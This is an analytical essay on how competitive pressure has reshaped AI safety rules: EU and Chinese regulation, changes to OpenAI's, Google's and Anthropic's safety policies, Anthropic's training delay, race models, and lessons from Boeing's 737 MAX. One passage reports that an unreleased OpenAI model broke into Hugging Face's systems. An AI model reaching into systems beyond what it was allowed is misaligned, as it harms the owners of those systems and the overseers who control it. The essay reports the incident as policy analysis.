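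### A delay in Europe and a plan in China

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for "high-risk" uses in areas like hiring, credit and policing. Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data and let people oversee the results. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk AI. It said the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, and it presented the delay as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that most of the high-risk duties would begin in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028.

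A company whose software ranks job applicants therefore gets 16 more months. Europe hasn't repealed the duties, which stay mostly the same, but anyone the software wrongly rejects in 2027 will have less protection than the original law promised. The missing standards were a real problem. A fixed delay also gives companies less reason to lobby for another one than an open-ended delay would, though it doesn't rule one out.

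The same agreement added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It kept the schedule for the rules on general-purpose models, including the duty to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most powerful ones. Those rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. So Europe mainly delayed protection against everyday harms like unfair hiring, while the rules on the most catastrophic harms stayed on schedule.

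China also changed direction. The government had listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). This is still only a plan, and how strict the rules are will depend on their final text. But it weakens the argument some Americans make against safety rules, which is that China won't have any.

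### Company safeguards that depend on rivals

The largest AI companies have published policies that describe dangerous capabilities and the precautions each capability requires. Since 2025, three of these companies have made some precautions depend on what other companies do.

OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could argue that blocking 80% would be enough because attackers will use the rival's model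 anyway.

That reasoning may be correct in a particular case, but Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both the clause and OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 similarly warns that its precautions may protect society only if all the relevant companies take them, and that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others do. The same month, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, citing global competition for leadership in AI. In September 2025 it strengthened the framework by adding harmful manipulation as a danger to test for and extending safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

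Anthropic made the most important change. In February 2026, it announced a new version of its policy that dropped its promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. According to Semafor, one executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen." It gave up the promise because of a race it expected, before the promise had made it fall behind.

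In place of the old promise, Anthropic made conditional ones. Suppose it is about to build a model that could replace its entire research staff:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.
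- If a careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies.

A binding promise would matter most in the last case, because that is when the company would be most tempted to hurry. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause even when its conditional promises don't require it to, but that leaves the decision to the company.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The new policy replaces a firm limit with a duty to explain, as happened in California. It requires regular reports on the overall risk from the company's models, with outside review in some cases, and commits the company to trying to match a competitor's better safeguards if they cost no more.

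Anthropic made some smaller changes to its policy just as a rule was about to apply. On May 14, 2025, it dropped a security standard's requirement to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released its first model under that standard. Anthropic said the dangers in question came mostly from ordinary users and not from theft, which is plausible. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it was badly designed or because it was inconvenient.

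California's SB 53 may not make it harder for Anthropic to change its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements like SB 53's in separate documents, so a change to the policy need not change what the state can enforce.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI tightened its practices in the summer of 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At about the same time, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's safety policy. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding in September and said it required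 stronger safeguards.

OpenAI paused two weeks of training on models it planned to deploy and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. It also added monitoring and began to rewrite its safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the monitoring increases the computing required by about 20%. By accepting this increase, OpenAI showed that it does not care only about speed.

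But the Financial Times reported that in July, just before these changes, OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*). A company that rewrites its policy just as a model reaches the highest threshold could make the policy stricter or more convenient for itself.

OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on common thresholds and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. It argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its promise to pause, while OpenAI is using it to ask for stricter rules for everyone.

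### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, nine months after that promise disappeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, although no published rule had clearly required it to. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wrote that the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

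Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

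Two or three days is about 5% to 7% of the six-week delay. The effect is probably this small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay. They can test new methods on smaller models in December and use them when the big run starts in January, which makes up much of the lost time. The estimate also leaves out the better security Anthropic says it wanted from the delay. If that security stops a foreign government from stealing the weights, the benefit could far outweigh the loss of two or three days.

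Amodei also announced that Anthropic will try a measure that may matter more, waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. The delays can add up because the wait applies to every such model. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to consider would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

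Some readers doubted that the training delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public lie. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and they might be able to settle the question if the company lets them publish what they see.

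Amodei still considers a full halt "infeasible and undesirable," partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on speed, and he thinks a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling." Lifland supports several of these proposals but thinks American companies can't make the risk very small by slowing down on their own. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

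The delay is evidence that a company can slow down despite competitive pressure. It is weaker evidence that safety rules can withstand that pressure, because the company chose the delay's length and conditions and could start training at any time without breaking a law.

### What changed, and under what pressure

| Rule | Stated pressure | Result by early December 2026 | Limit or procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
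| Biden's 2023 AI order | American innovation and leadership | Revoked in January 2025 | Procedure removed |
| State AI laws in general | A patchwork of rules; competition with China | Senate rejected a moratorium 99–1; no federal statute overrides them | Neither so far |
| Colorado AI Act | Federal objections to "onerous" state laws | Replaced with a weaker law in May 2026 | Mostly procedure |
| California's SB 53 | Protecting the public while the industry grows | In force, without the release ban and audits of SB 1047 | Procedure added; proposed limit dropped |
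| New York's RAISE Act | A shared benchmark with California | In force from January 2027, without its release ban | Procedure added; proposed limit dropped |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Missing standards; competitiveness | Most postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 | Both, in timing only |
| Chinese AI law and standards | Safety throughout an AI system's life | Announced in November 2026 | Neither yet |
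| White House accord | Public confidence in AI | Six companies signed | Voluntary procedure added |
| Federal consumer protection law | Possible violations by AI companies | FTC investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI | Neither; existing law applied |
| OpenAI's safety policy | Rivals without safeguards; later, more dangerous models | Exception added in 2025; pauses and a rewrite in 2026 | Limit made conditional; procedure added |
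| Google's safety policy | Protection works only if others join | Adoption may depend on rivals; new dangers and reviews added | Limit made conditional; procedure added |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Rivals that keep going | Dropped in February 2026; risk reports added | Limit made conditional; procedure added |
| Anthropic's next training run | Security and alignment | Delayed by at least six weeks | Temporary, voluntary limit |

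## How far the infrastructure cases predict the fate of AI rules

Some critics see the changes to nuclear and environmental rules as a preview of what will happen to AI safety rules. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Governments and AI companies, under pressure to win a race, loosened safety rules that had stood for decades.
- AI safety rules are newer, and they slow the race more directly because they apply to the models themselves.
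- So AI safety rules should give way sooner.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the reasoning he sums up as "win first, tidy up later." An official who accepts this reasoning for reactors could easily apply it to AI models. Abiri thinks it is bad reasoning, partly because a lead in AI disappears within months, but it can still persuade legislators. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thought that racing leads directly to more lobbying for deregulation.

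The premise about governments and companies is only partly true. Congress and the Supreme Court made the largest environmental changes, mostly for reasons older than the AI boom. A race doesn't always weaken safety rules either. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race with China is displacing methods of risk analysis from the Cold War. But American nuclear researchers developed those methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, fallout from weapons tests had turned the public against radiation of any kind, and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered two major safety studies to restore trust in nuclear power.

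Only some AI rules can seriously delay a company, and the infrastructure cases predict the fate of those rules better than the fate of disclosure rules. A company that wants a huge data center may wait years for zoning approval, while the paperwork that California's SB 53 requires hardly slows anyone down. A company in a hurry therefore has more reason to fight the zoning board than SB 53. The AI rules that could have delayed a model were the proposed bans on releasing unreasonably risky models and Anthropic's promise to pause. All of these are gone, as the infrastructure cases would predict.

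### Faster permits and safer models as separate aims

Another view is that the infrastructure cases are weak evidence about the fate of AI rules, because someone can want more power plants and still want limits on dangerous models. Anthropic took both positions within two months in 2025.

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) estimated that the US AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. It suggested leasing military and Energy Department land to developers so they could avoid state and local zoning. It also proposed more categorical exclusions from environmental review, national security exemptions for large AI projects, and a narrow law exempting data centers on federal sites from NEPA. Critics of the infrastructure reforms object to changes of this kind, although Anthropic added that the United States should not adopt China's approach to permits.

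In September, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, warning that without such a law, companies might "dial back" their safety programs to compete. In March, it had already asked the White House to oversee tests of AI models for national security risks, as Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*.

The Biden administration also pursued both faster permitting and AI safety. The White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025) urged faster permits for data centers and listed Biden's 2023 order on AI safety among the steps already taken.

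Other politicians have treated AI rules and data center rules differently. Governor Hochul weakened New York's AI safety bill and then paused large data centers. Trump's December 2025 order targeted state AI laws but mostly left state rules on data centers alone. The desire to win the AI race doesn't fully explain these decisions, because it should have led to looser rules of both kinds.

Anthropic is weaker evidence for this view than it first appears. Anthropic said SB 53 would formalize what it and many of its competitors already did, so supporting the bill required little change from the company. It dropped its promise to pause, which could have delayed it by months. A company that wanted an exemption from model testing could also use Anthropic's case for national security exemptions from environmental review. So a company's views on AI safety can't be inferred from its request for faster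 permits, but the infrastructure cases show which arguments officials are willing to accept.

### How much the cases should change a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a rough idea of how much these cases matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that governments yield whenever anyone invokes a race. If that is true, the loosening since 2025 was very likely, say 90%. But if it is false, governments might still have loosened the rules for other reasons, and how much the 50% estimate should change depends heavily on how likely that was.

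| Chance of the loosening if governments don't generally yield to races | Calculation | Updated probability that they do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) | 60% |
| 20% | 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10) | 82% |

The 0.45 is the 50% starting point times 90%. The other number in each sum is 50% times the figure in the first column.

For most of the cases, 60% seems closer. The permitting act had been in development for years, and Britain's nuclear reforms responded to decades of expensive projects. But it's hard to imagine the Justice Department trying to end the lawsuit over xAI's turbines without the race, so 20% may be fairer there.

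The reactor orders, the data center order, the acid rain memo, the coal plant orders and the NRC's radiation proposal all came from one administration that wanted looser rules for several reasons, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Updating again for each loosened rule would overstate the probability, because five independent cases, each as weak as the one in the first row, would raise the probability from 50% to 88%.

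Cases where governments held firm are evidence too. Texas and federal regulators tightened some grid rules during the same race, so governments don't always yield. If the claim is only that they usually yield, a refusal might be 30% likely if the claim is true and 60% likely if it isn't. One refusal would then lower the probability that the claim is true from 60% back to 43%.

The infrastructure cases should change a forecast about a particular AI law by much less than they change an opinion about whether governments usually yield. Suppose the law has a 70% chance of being weakened if governments usually yield, and a 40% chance if they don't. Someone who thinks it 50% likely that governments usually yield would put the law's chance of being weakened at 55%. If the infrastructure cases raise that 50% to 60%, the forecast rises to 58%, and if they raise it to 82%, the forecast rises to 65%.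 These inputs are invented, but the same should hold for any reasonable ones.

### The race model

The idea that racing erodes safety also has a mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. The model works like this:

- Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
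- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins the race.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.
- Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

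In a race between two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level, *s*, by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, and each extra win is worth *s*. But the cut also makes a disaster one point more likely in the half of races the team would have won anyway, which offsets half a point of the gain. Cutting safety therefore benefits a team as long as *s* is above one half, so both teams settle at one half. The general formula is *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × the number of teams), up to a maximum of 1.

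| Situation | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, as above | 1/2 | 50% |
| Three teams | 1/3 | 67% |
| Two teams, half the enmity | 1 | 0% |
| Two teams, skill twice as important (μ = 2) | 1 | 0% |
| Two teams that know each other's capability | 1/3 on average | 67% |

The last row is the surprising one. In that version, a team that knows its rival is close behind can't be very cautious. The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, so with *e* = 1 a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2.

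The model has no government, so it fits companies' voluntary policies better than laws. It also gives some support to the case for faster permits. If faster permits made every team equally more capable, the gaps between teams would stay the same and no team would have a new reason to cut safety. If they widened America's lead over China, the leader could be more careful. But the leading American companies are often each other's closest rivals, and they would all get the faster permits. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who calls the race with China largely a fiction and says the real race is among mostly American companies.

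The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. Readers in an online discussion, *AI arms race*, objected that a system may need some safety to work at all, and one suggested adding a government regulator. Later models changed other assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds and careless teams risk a setback of their own. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out about a careless team and refuse its product. Both changes give a team selfish reasons to be careful. By contrast, the players in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) fear coming second so much that they race however large the catastrophe might be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is in no one's interest because it makes opponents more likely to race too.

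*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested the idea on pairs of people, who chose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe one of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They tended to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind did it more than players who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so the experiment needs repeating. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, while an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

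*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies rules that bind every company. In the model, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on how much computing power they devote to making AI more capable would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. One lab slowing down alone achieves much less. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative scenario, so the comparison is more useful than the numbers.

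Gan also finds that openness slows the race, because the labs in Gan's model publish their discoveries at once and nobody can get ahead. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but the teams in their model only learn how strong their rivals are.

If these models are roughly right, voluntary promises should fail first, and companies should be more willing to accept a law that also binds their competitors. That fits the American record better than the prediction that all AI rules will collapse, since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but SB 53 is in force. The White House accord covers six companies, but in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains as much from going faster.

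### What makes a rule last

The infrastructure cases are more useful for showing which rules survive pressure. Five features seem to help.

| Feature | Rule that had it | Rule that lacked it | AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Limits on emergency orders for power plants, which a court enforced | Energy Department reactor orders, rewritten in secret | State laws have it; the accord and company policies don't |
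| Independent regulator | The NRC's radiation model, which it kept despite the president's criticism | ALARA at Energy Department reactors, dropped by memo | No US equivalent of the NRC |
| Measurable limit | Annual dose limit for workers, unchanged | ALARA, which the NRC also plans to drop | Reporting deadlines, but no agreed measure of catastrophic risk |
| Organized beneficiaries | Local zoning, defended by neighbors | Safeguards for workers at test reactors | Almost everyone benefits, but few people organize |
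| Remembered accident | Texas's power to disconnect data centers, passed after a deadly winter storm | Wetland protection | No disaster on that scale |

None of these is enough alone. NEPA is a statute, but Congress still weakened its remedies. A numeric limit doesn't help much if officials can delete it, as the Energy Department did with its cap on radioactive material in sewers.

Whether a rule survives may depend most on whether those who benefit from it are organized. Angry voters are the most likely reason Congress left local zoning alone. AI safety rules have no neighbors to defend them, but companies that already follow the rules may defend them because they want their competitors to follow them too. Anthropic backed SB 53 partly because it would create "a level playing field." Such companies will probably defend disclosure rules, but they have less reason to defend a limit that would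 block their own next model.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Aviation had statutes, detailed standards and a dedicated regulator when Boeing developed the 737 MAX, and two of the planes still crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved companies do some certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, the company's own employees do this work, in a unit that the FAA (2026) describes as an independent group inside the company that represents the agency.

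Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air's in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines' in March 2019, killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Boeing was under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan," as Airline Weekly noted in *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

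The most worrying finding for AI is that Boeing and the FAA both suggested the plane had complied with the regulations, yet competition still made people less safe. AI laws could fail in the same way, so it isn't enough to ask whether they remain in force.

The crashes also show how long an accident can keep rules strict. In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for finished 737 MAX planes, and in 2022 it did the same for 787s. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in midair in January 2024, the FAA also capped production of the model at 38 a month. By the summer of 2026, the cap had risen to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

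The FAA gave Boeing back the authority to issue final certificates in July 2026. For months before that, the two had tested the change by issuing certificates in alternate weeks, and both had found similar production quality. This is a much better way to relax a rule than anything the Energy Department did with its reactor orders. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so it may have been unusually careful.

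It also covered only the last check on each finished plane, while the crashes came from a design flaw. The FAA has kept more control over design. It approved another version, the MAX-7, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review, and said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other critical systems (FAA, 2026). It required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts to meet an aircraft certification law and accident investigators' recommendations. The tougher design rules still applied seven years after the second crash, even as Boeing regained some of its freedom.

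AI companies have more freedom than Boeing did. Boeing's employees applied the FAA's standards, while an AI company under SB 53 writes its own framework, tests its own model and decides whether the model passes. To repeat the FAA's experiment with AI, a government would need its own testers to examine the same models, and it would need the power to block a release if they found something the company had missed. Bans on risky releases would have come closest to providing that power, but California and New York left them out of their laws.
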